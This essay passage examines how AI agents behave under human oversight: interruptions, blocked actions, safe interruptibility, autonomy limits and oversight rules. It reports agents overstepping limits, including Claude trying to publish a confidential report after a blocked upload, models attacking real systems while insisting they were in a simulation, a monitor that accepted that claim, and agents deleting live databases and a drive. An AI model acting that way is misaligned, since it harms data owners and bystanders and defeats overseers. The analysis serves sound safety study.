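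Training could reinforce this. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, and tired users approve any fluent plan, the model would learn to win approval by writing fluently without getting better at the task. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

Some proposals reduce the number of handoffs between agent and reviewer. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they relate. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgment. Other proposals deliberately slow reviewers down, for example by asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Employers could also require breaks, move people between tasks, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

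One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations would help, but point out that explanations can be wrong or encourage too much trust, and that no interface can make up for an exhausting shift.

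Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and few are supported by evidence from people supervising AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike interfaces that make them think harder, and that measuring how people review an agent's actions is a form of workplace surveillance.

The proposal to plant known errors in an agent's work would at least produce the missing data. A company could replace one approval prompt in every hundred with a harmless test command that reviewers should reject, measure how often they catch it, and send them on a break when the rate drops. Reviewers would also see bad commands more often, which might help them stay alert.

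## How an AI agent behaves when it is interrupted or blocked

The fourth premise of the argument against frequent handoffs is that interrupting an agent makes its own behavior more variable. Approving a command shouldn't have this effect, because the agent then continues as it would have without the approval prompt.

An interruption that brings something new can affect the agent. The user may supply the task in pieces, so the agent starts without knowing everything it needs. The task or the files may change while the agent is working. Or someone may refuse an action, and the agent does something else.

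### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi tested the effect of splitting an instruction across several messages. One of their math problems asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only when the boy will be ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the other facts one message at a time. The researchers split 600 instructions this way, for tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents. They tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations, with another model playing the user.

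On average, the models performed 39 percent worse when the instruction arrived over several messages than when it arrived all at once. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models kept about 95 percent of their original performance, so the rewording caused little of the drop.

Most of the loss was in consistency. The models' scores in their best runs fell by 16 percent, while the gap between good and bad runs grew by 112 percent. For the same instruction, the best and worst runs differed by about 50 points out of 100.

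The models tended to attempt a full answer too early and fill the gaps with guesses. They then relied on those answers even after the user supplied the missing facts. Performance dropped about as much for more capable models as for weaker ones.

Removing deliberate randomness reduced GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model had the complete instruction, but only from 41.0 to 31.8 when the instruction came in pieces. Presumably even a small early difference can lead the model to a different guess, which it then builds on.

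Repeating the facts helped somewhat. The table gives two models' average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in the original wording | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating the earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
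| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The models still scored well below their original scores after a full restatement at the end, perhaps because their earlier wrong answers remained in the conversation. A user who has corrected an agent several times might therefore get better results by starting a new session with one complete instruction.

In May 2026, Chen, Wu and Leskovec wrote in *Found in Conversation* that even the most advanced models still did worse when information came over several turns. They reduced the loss in small models by using a copy of each model that was given the whole task at once. The model was trained to give similar responses to the copy's when it was given the task in pieces. After this training, models from four families reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance.

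*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to models misunderstanding what users mean, rather than to a lack of ability. It argues that making models larger won't be enough. Its remedy is a second model that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. If either remedy works for large agents, this part of the fourth premise describes a fault that developers can fix.

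Laban and Hayashi's findings are most relevant when a user adds a requirement midway, such as when a programmer mentions halfway through a job that the new library must also work on old computers. Splitting an instruction into just two messages caused the problem in both models the researchers tested for this.

### Changes partway through a task

Suppose a coding agent waits two hours for approval while a colleague edits a file that the agent has already read. The conversation still contains the old version, so the agent may resume with a plan that no longer fits the file. Researchers have tested a similar situation, in which the user's instructions change and the model must also drop an outdated assumption.

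Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, let models start reasoning about math and programming problems, then inserted a correction. In one problem, judges scored bands on a scale that began at 0, and the correction changed the starting point to 1. The models needed each correction to get the right answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 60 percent when the correction came late.

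When corrections came 30 percent of the way through the reasoning, roughly 80 percent of the resulting errors were what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questioned whether the correction was right and went on with the original problem. This happened even though the researchers had told the models in advance to expect updates.

Wu and colleagues also tried telling the models to answer faster. On hard problems, some models stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy by up to 30 percent. Claude Code users often interrupt because the agent is slow, so an impatient message might do harm even if it contains no new facts.

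The wording of an interruption made a large difference. The researchers added a short note, written as if by the model, saying that the correction really came from the user. The note eliminated the loss on two easier sets of math problems and reduced it on harder ones. In most cases, the model also did less work than starting again would have required.

These experiments mainly used models whose internal workings are public, because companies don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning of proprietary models. The models also worked without tools and were interrupted only once.

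Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested agents on 165 tasks on websites such as an online shop, a forum and a map. A simulated user interrupted the agent to add, correct or withdraw a requirement. By default, the interruption came after 60 percent of the number of steps the agent had taken in an uninterrupted run. The agent then continued from the page it was on.

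In one task, an agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it updated the form and recalculated the route before answering.

Still, the agents usually did better with more updates, as the following success rates show.

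| Model | No updates | One update | Two updates | Three updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5% | 21% | 36% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 15% | 33% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5% | 12% | 21% | 21% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 3% | 12% | 13% | 14% |

The agents in the first column never got the facts in the updates, so it isn't surprising that most of them failed. The table shows that an agent can use information it receives partway through a task, but it doesn't show that interruption is harmless. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that had the whole request from the start.

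There are also signs that interruptions can do harm. In the test where the user added one requirement, the six models completed 105 tasks without receiving the addition, but failed 20 of those tasks (19 percent) when they did receive it. Some of these failures could be due to chance, because an agent may succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. With the addition, Claude Opus 4.5 failed only one task that it had completed without it, and completed 70 that it had failed.

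The updates made agents more successful but also made individual results harder to predict. For a forecaster who knew only Claude Opus 4.5's success rate, the best forecast would have an average squared error of about 0.05 with no updates and 0.24 with three. Few users would withhold the updates for the sake of predictability, because without them the agent usually fails.

### When a blocked agent tries something else

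An agent still has its goal after one of its actions is blocked. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode's classifier blocked this attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

The first upload failed for a technical reason, but a refusal can leave an agent in the same position. The user knows which action the agent won't take, but may not know what it will try next. A refusal can also lead the user to assume wrongly that the matter is closed.

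Anthropic says that when a classifier blocks one of Claude Code's actions, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, which lets it finish many tasks without help. Blocks are fairly common in ordinary work. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 percent of sessions over several months contained at least one. Anthropic doesn't say how often the agent's next attempt was worse than the blocked action.

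Even rare bad substitutes could cancel the benefit of blocking. Suppose an agent attempts 100 actions that would each cause 10 units of harm, and a rule blocks them all. In 90 cases the agent stops or finds a harmless alternative, in nine it does something equally harmful, and in one it does something that causes 1,000 units of harm. The total is:

90 × 0 + 9 × 10 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,090

Without the rule, the total would have been 1,000 units of harm. These numbers are invented, and a second check on the substitute could change the result completely. If the classifier stopped the worst action, as it did with the report, only 90 units would remain.

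Microsoft has proposed a stricter approach for its own models. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Bishop's (2026) *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* reports that the draft also forbids models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. An overseer who can read the agent's reasoning is more likely to notice a bad substitute for a blocked action before the agent takes it.

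An agent that followed this rule would be easier to predict after a block, because it would give up any plan that required breaking the limit. But it would complete fewer tasks and create more handoffs, because somebody would have to decide what to do next each time it gave up. That person would at least be dealing with an agent that had stopped.

It can also be hard to tell a workaround from a sensible alternative. An agent might run tests on another approved machine because the test server is down, or publish a confidential report because a drive is unavailable. Both actions replace a step that failed for a technical reason, but only the first is reasonable. A rule against evading refusals wouldn't have covered the failed upload, which wasn't a refusal. The agent would also have needed to recognize that publishing the report broke a rule about confidential data.

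Nobody knows yet how well Microsoft's models will follow the company's AI code of conduct. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reports that the company opened a six-week public consultation on the draft and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. A principle learned in training is also weaker than a limit enforced by software, because the model can misjudge whether the principle applies.

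### Interruptions during training

Interruptions can have a longer-lasting effect if the agent learns from them. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), focusing on agents that learn by reinforcement: they try actions and come to prefer those that earn more reward.

The following example adapts one of theirs, with invented rewards. A warehouse robot can stay inside and sort boxes, which earns 6 points, or drive outside and fetch a box, which earns 10. Its owner wants it to fetch boxes. But the robot mustn't get wet, so when it rains the owner presses a button that makes it drive back inside, and it earns nothing for that trip.

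Suppose it rains on half the trips. A robot that learns from the average result will value going outside at 5 points, so it will start staying inside even on dry days. If s is the share of trips that the owner stops, the learned value of going outside is:

10 × (1 − s)

The robot prefers to stay inside once s, the rate at which its owner stops it, exceeds 40 percent. Identical robots in a dry city and a rainy one would therefore learn different habits, even though their owners wanted the same thing from them. Someone who knew a robot's task but not how often its owner had stopped it couldn't predict which habit it would have.

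Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. A method called Sarsa updates the value of an action using the next action that the agent actually takes. When the owner sends the robot back, the zero for that trip lowers the value of having gone outside. Another method, Q-learning, uses the best next action available:

value of going outside = reward for driving out + value of the best next action

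Going outside earns nothing by itself, but the best next action, fetching a box, earns 10 points. Q-learning therefore assigns going outside a value of 10 points no matter how often the owner presses the button, as long as the robot gets enough chances to learn the value of fetching a box.

An agent that loses reward whenever someone interrupts it by pressing a button has a reason to keep people away from the button. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to keep agents from learning either to avoid interruptions or to seek them out. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it. They proved that Q-learning has this property under suitable conditions, and that a small change gives it to Sarsa.

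The result depends on how the interruption works. The button replaces the robot's next action, so Q-learning can still assign fetching its full value. If the owner instead picked up the robot while it was trying to fetch a box, fetching would fail half the time, and Q-learning too would assign it 5 points.

A language model usually doesn't learn permanently from a single session, so a programmer who refuses a command isn't retraining the agent. But if a developer trains a model on many attempts at tasks and gives no reward for those that end with a question or a refused command, the model could learn to avoid asking, or to choose actions that reviewers are unlikely to stop. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs concern much simpler learning methods, so they can't show how likely this is, but they do show that a developer can sometimes keep interruptions from distorting what an agent learns and still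 be able to interrupt it.

### Pauses that reduce uncertainty

Some pauses make the result more predictable, because the agent learns something it would otherwise have guessed. Anthropic found in its February 2026 study that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. About 13 percent of its stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 21 percent were to gather test results or other diagnostic information.

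This suggests that the agent can recognize some of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as its planning mode may affect the numbers. The study also didn't measure whether the answers improved the work.

Some experiments have found that AI systems perform better when they ask people for help. Zou and colleagues describe work by Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi, who trained models to ask about ambiguous requests by having them consider how the conversation might continue. This improved the models' later answers. Another system, ReHAC, learned when to bring in a person during a multi-step task, and performed better with a limited amount of well-timed help. Both systems learned to choose when to ask, so these results don't show that more questions are always better.

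A simple calculation shows why that choice matters. Suppose asking a question always gets the right answer but has a 5 percent chance of derailing the agent.

| Request | Chance of failure without asking | Chance of failure after asking | Forecasting error without asking | Forecasting error after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 40% | 5% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Clear | 2% | 5% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

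The forecasting error is the average squared error of the best forecast, as in the earlier calculations. Asking a question makes the agent more successful and more predictable on the ambiguous request, but less successful and less predictable on the clear one. As with reviewing each step, asking helps only if it prevents more failures than it causes.

An agent can make a question less disruptive by asking it early. The models Wu and colleagues tested had more trouble with late corrections, and those Laban and Hayashi tested did far better when they had every fact in one message. Before editing anything, an agent replacing an outdated library could ask which computers the program must run on. It could then begin the work from a single instruction that includes the answer.

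## Which limits keep an agent predictable

The fifth premise of the argument against frequent handoffs is that fuller autonomy adds less uncertainty than it removes. With fewer handoffs, people have fewer chances to misread a prompt or disrupt the agent's work. But when something goes wrong, the agent may continue longer before anyone notices, and the mistake may affect more people or be impossible to undo.

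### Damage before anyone can step in

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, makes this objection to weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A machine's "damage potential" is the harm it could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the machine works and how long a person takes to respond. A rough version for an AI agent is:

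damage = harmful actions per minute × harm per action × minutes until someone stops it

An agent that wrongly deletes 50 customer records a minute deletes 500 if somebody stops it after ten minutes, and 24,000 if it runs for eight hours before anyone checks.

Scharre's main example is the Patriot, a US air-defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. People took part in both decisions to fire and didn't prevent the mistakes, but they could halt the system once they realized what had happened. Scharre thinks a Patriot nobody could halt might have shot down many more friendly aircraft, because the conditions that led to one of the mistakes would probably have recurred.

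A poor reviewer may still be worth having if the agent repeats its mistakes. A reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of bad actions, like the testers in Anthropic's study, will probably miss the first one. If the agent takes the same bad action ten times and each review is independent, the reviewer has about a 77 percent chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.864^10). In practice, a reviewer who misunderstood the first command may well approve the other nine too.

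People can limit the damage only if they have time to act. Scharre calls a steering wheel "the illusion of control" for an inattentive passenger in fast, dense traffic, but thinks an attentive person in a slow car could prevent real harm.

Identical machines can also fail together. Eight F-22 fighters lost their computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. If a company runs 100 copies of an agent, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any month, it should expect an average of one failure a month. The standard deviation is about 1 if the failures are independent, but about 10 if a shared flaw makes all the copies fail together. In that case, no copies fail in 99 months out of 100, on average, and all 100 fail in the other month.

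Rare but severe failures have a similar effect. In the following invented example, a small failure causes 1 unit of harm and a large one causes 200.

| | Frequent review | Little review |
|---|---|---|
| Small failures per 1,000 tasks | 20 | 4 |
| Large failures per 1,000 tasks | 0 | 1 |
| Average squared error in forecasting whether a task fails | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Average squared error in forecasting what a task's failures cost | 0.020 | 40 |

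When an agent's work gets little review, it is easier to predict whether a task will fail but much harder to predict the cost. A programmer deciding whether to check a result may care more about predicting failure, while an insurer may care more about predicting the cost.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues argue more broadly that risks to people grow as users give up control. They reviewed research, surveys and products, and found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy but no clear benefit. They expect agents to become less consistent as autonomy rises, because several sources of inconsistency interact. But they point out that an agent's decisions, unlike a person's, don't vary with mood, hunger or sleep. They knew of no rigorous research on how consistent agents are.

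"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent that works for hours inside a sandbox without asking anyone doesn't fit that definition, so the paper's argument supports limiting what an agent can do at least as much as requiring approval for each step. The paper also recounts how US computers wrongly indicated in 1980 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems, so a single well-informed check was enough.

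### What 695 incidents can show

To study how failures change as autonomy rises, Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted their 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, such as unnoticed errors, stop commands that don't work and damage that nobody can repair. All 12 occurred at both low autonomy (453 incidents) and high autonomy (242), but the failures differed in form, in how many people they reached and in whether anyone could reverse them.

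At low autonomy, an unnoticed error was usually in something a person would read. For example, Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. At high autonomy, the error could already be doing harm. A coding agent from the company Lovable wrote an access check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

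Some failures harmed people who had never used the agent. One agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the person's place. Other failures were too fast to stop. A coding agent doing a routine job for PocketOS deleted the company's live database and the backups in about nine seconds. In 60 incidents, people could see a failure but had no real chance to stop it, and 54 of those involved high autonomy.

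These counts don't give failure rates, because nobody knows how many tasks each group performed. If both groups performed the same number of tasks, the low-autonomy systems had nearly twice as many incidents per task. If the low-autonomy systems performed ten times as many tasks, the high-autonomy systems had about five times as many incidents per task. The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy ones in the later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer technology.

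Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form a failure takes but not whether one occurs. Their data support only the weaker claim that low autonomy doesn't rule out any of the 12 kinds of failure. It could still make some of them much rarer. They also developed the categories mostly from low-autonomy incidents, and they acknowledge that this may partly explain why the high-autonomy incidents needed no new categories.

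### Agents that took real systems for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, with no human messages between the models' actions.

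Anthropic said in July that the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the sessions with altered evidence. The models tended to dismiss signs that the systems were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Clearer signs didn't meaningfully change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

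An internal research model eventually recognized that the systems were real and stopped. But when Anthropic reran that session from various points, the model usually continued, so the original run alone would have given the wrong idea of what the model tends to do.

In a simulated version of the problem, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models are safer, but their individual runs are slightly harder to predict. The best forecast has an average squared error of 0.21 for the newer models and 0.16 for Mythos 5.

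Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. The models were also running without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products, and they had been instructed to carry out an attack. Still, the incidents are evidence against the fifth premise, because a long run without a person let the models act harmfully on a mistaken assumption for hours.

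Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. To prevent them, somebody needed to check before the tests began that the limit everyone was relying on was in place, but nobody needed to approve every command.

### Six designs for one task

Fuller autonomy is easier to defend when something other than human supervision limits the damage. Suppose a company asks an agent to clean up a database of 200,000 customers by deleting accounts that nobody has used for five years. The agent finds 40,000 such accounts and needs about 60 commands to delete them. But 3,000 of the accounts belong to customers with ten-year warranties who had no reason to log in, and the request doesn't mention warranties.

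The table compares six ways to limit or oversee the agent. "Spread" means how many people or systems a failure reaches. Nobody has tested all six against one another, so the last three columns are judgments.

| Design | Handoffs | What the overseer must know | Typical failure | Frequency of failures | Spread | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | None during the task | What access the job needs, and whether the limits are on | A limit is missing or too loose | Little change within the limits | Confined to what the agent can reach | Capped, if the limits exclude the worst actions |
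| Step approval | About 60 | What each command will do | The overseer approves by reflex | Lower only if review prevents more errors than it causes | Lower if the overseer stops a repeated error | Lower if the overseer recognizes the worst commands |
| Plan approval | One, at the start | Whether the approach suits the data | The plan omits something, or the agent departs from it | Lower for misunderstandings | Little change once work starts | Lower if the plan rules out irreversible steps |
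| Escalation | None to a few | What the agent is asking, and why | The agent doesn't recognize the problem | Lower for problems it recognizes | Lower if it asks early | Lower if it asks before acting |
| Automated checks | Usually none | What the checks can detect | Every copy has the same blind spot | Lower for recognizable dangers | Wide if many agents share a flawed check | Lower if the checks block the worst actions |
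| Review afterward with undo | One, at the end | What changed, and what else it affected | Some effects are permanent | No change | Can grow until the review | Lower if the undo works in time |

With scope limits, the company could let the agent archive accounts but not delete them, and archive at most 2,000 a day. The agent would still archive the warranty customers' accounts, at an average of 150 a day. If complaints led the company to stop the job after two days, it would have about 300 accounts to restore instead of 3,000. The daily limit would make the job take 20 days. A limit also has to be as narrow as people think it is. The PocketOS agent used an access key meant for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete live data.

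Under step approval, the overseer sees a command to delete accounts with no login since a certain date. Even a careful overseer might approve it, because it is exactly what the company asked for and doesn't mention warranties. The overseer could stop the job at any of the 60 prompts, but none of them provides a new reason to do so.

An overseer who approves only the plan makes one decision about the whole approach. Someone who reads "delete all accounts unused for five years" might remember the warranties, particularly if the company chooses a reviewer who handles them. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. But if the reviewer doesn't think of the warranties when reading the plan, no later step will remind them.

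Escalation works if the agent notices something odd, such as a warranty number in an account it is about to delete, and takes it seriously. A single question could then save all 3,000 accounts, but the models in Anthropic's tests often didn't take such signs seriously.

An automated check could block any command that deletes more than 1,000 accounts or runs without a recent backup. This would stop the agent from emptying the database by mistake, but a batch of 1,000 accounts that included some warranty customers would still pass. Checks can also repeat an agent's mistake. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied most closely, auto mode's classifier would have blocked two. A different monitor, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

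With review afterward, the agent could move the accounts to a holding area for 30 days and send the company a report. Restoring 3,000 accounts might then take one command. But if the agent had also emailed the customers to say their warranties were void, restoring the accounts wouldn't undo the emails. The agent might also destroy the data needed to undo its actions. Google's Antigravity agent was clearing one project's temporary files when it deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Attempts to recover the files largely failed.

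The designs work better together. For this task, the company could have someone who knows about the warranties approve the plan, then let the agent archive 2,000 accounts a day without further approval. The company would have one planned handoff and could reverse a mistake that the reviewer missed. Step approval would be more useful if the 60 commands were payments to different suppliers, because each would need its own judgment and might be irreversible.

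### Making the remaining handoffs better

Some handoffs are worth keeping, so their design matters too. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way to record and pass on work that people and agents share. The protocol is still a draft, and its designers, who work at Brightbeam AI, say it needs trials and comparative studies.

Both sides of a handoff should start with the same settings. Drone crews have lost aircraft because the controls taking over were set differently from the ones in use. A programmer could similarly approve a deletion, wrongly believing that the agent was working on a test copy of the database. CHAP includes a workspace's mode in the shared record. In shadow mode, the software records the agent's output but doesn't deliver it. In trial mode, a person reviews every result, and in production mode, the organization's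 policy determines what people review. The approval screen should get these settings from the system rather than the agent, which may be wrong about them.

The person taking over also needs a summary of the current state. A CHAP handoff includes the work's status, the next action, anything blocking it and the rules in force. The recipient has to accept the handoff before taking over the task. For the database, the summary might show that the agent has archived 24,000 of 40,000 accounts, that no command is running, and that it needs to know whether to archive accounts with a warranty. The overseer could answer without reading hours of logs.

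An agent needs a safe default for when nobody answers. CHAP allows an agent to ask a narrow question with fixed choices, a deadline and a default answer. The database agent could ask whether to archive the warranty accounts, and skip them if it got no reply within 15 minutes. In the earlier queueing example, with the operator at 95 percent load, this deadline would limit every wait to 15 minutes, and at most about 22 percent of requests would get the default. But stopping or skipping isn't always safe. An agent halfway through moving live data may need to finish the move or reverse it.

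Organizations also need enough staff to handle peaks in requests, as the backlog from Waymo's cars showed. Agents that run the same software may all ask the same question after an update. If 200 agents ask at once and each answer takes two minutes, one person needs almost seven hours to answer them all. Grouping identical questions would reduce this to one two-minute answer, but a wrong answer would then affect all 200 agents.

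The CHAP protocol can record who approved an action and when, but its designers acknowledge that it can't protect against a person who approves something without reading it.

### Rules for human oversight

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that people can't approve every action as agents' tasks get longer. Their report on managing agents, a companion to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research priorities, recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's own framework also calls on organizations to define such checkpoints. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and limits chosen by the user as reasons for one.

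They also recommend that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent, using controls the agent can't tamper with. The response can be gradual. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, for example, first slows an agent's use of tools and shuts the agent down only in critical cases. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions into units that people can reverse together. The report mostly collects current practices and doesn't test which work best.

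Another recommendation is to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This would reduce handoffs where they help least, but a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. An agent with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure per task has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without one (0.99^300). The record also becomes less informative if the company changes the model or gives the agent new powers. A company might reasonably keep a checkpoint for actions that could destroy the business, however good the agent's record is.

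According to Bengio and colleagues, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to intervene or press a stop button, decide not to use the system, and disregard, override or reverse its output. A person can have all these powers without having to approve every action.

The requirement doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Such systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

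An agent that tidies a customer database would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner would have to decide how to oversee it. A stop button alone wouldn't be enough for an agent that can delete a live database and its backups in nine seconds.
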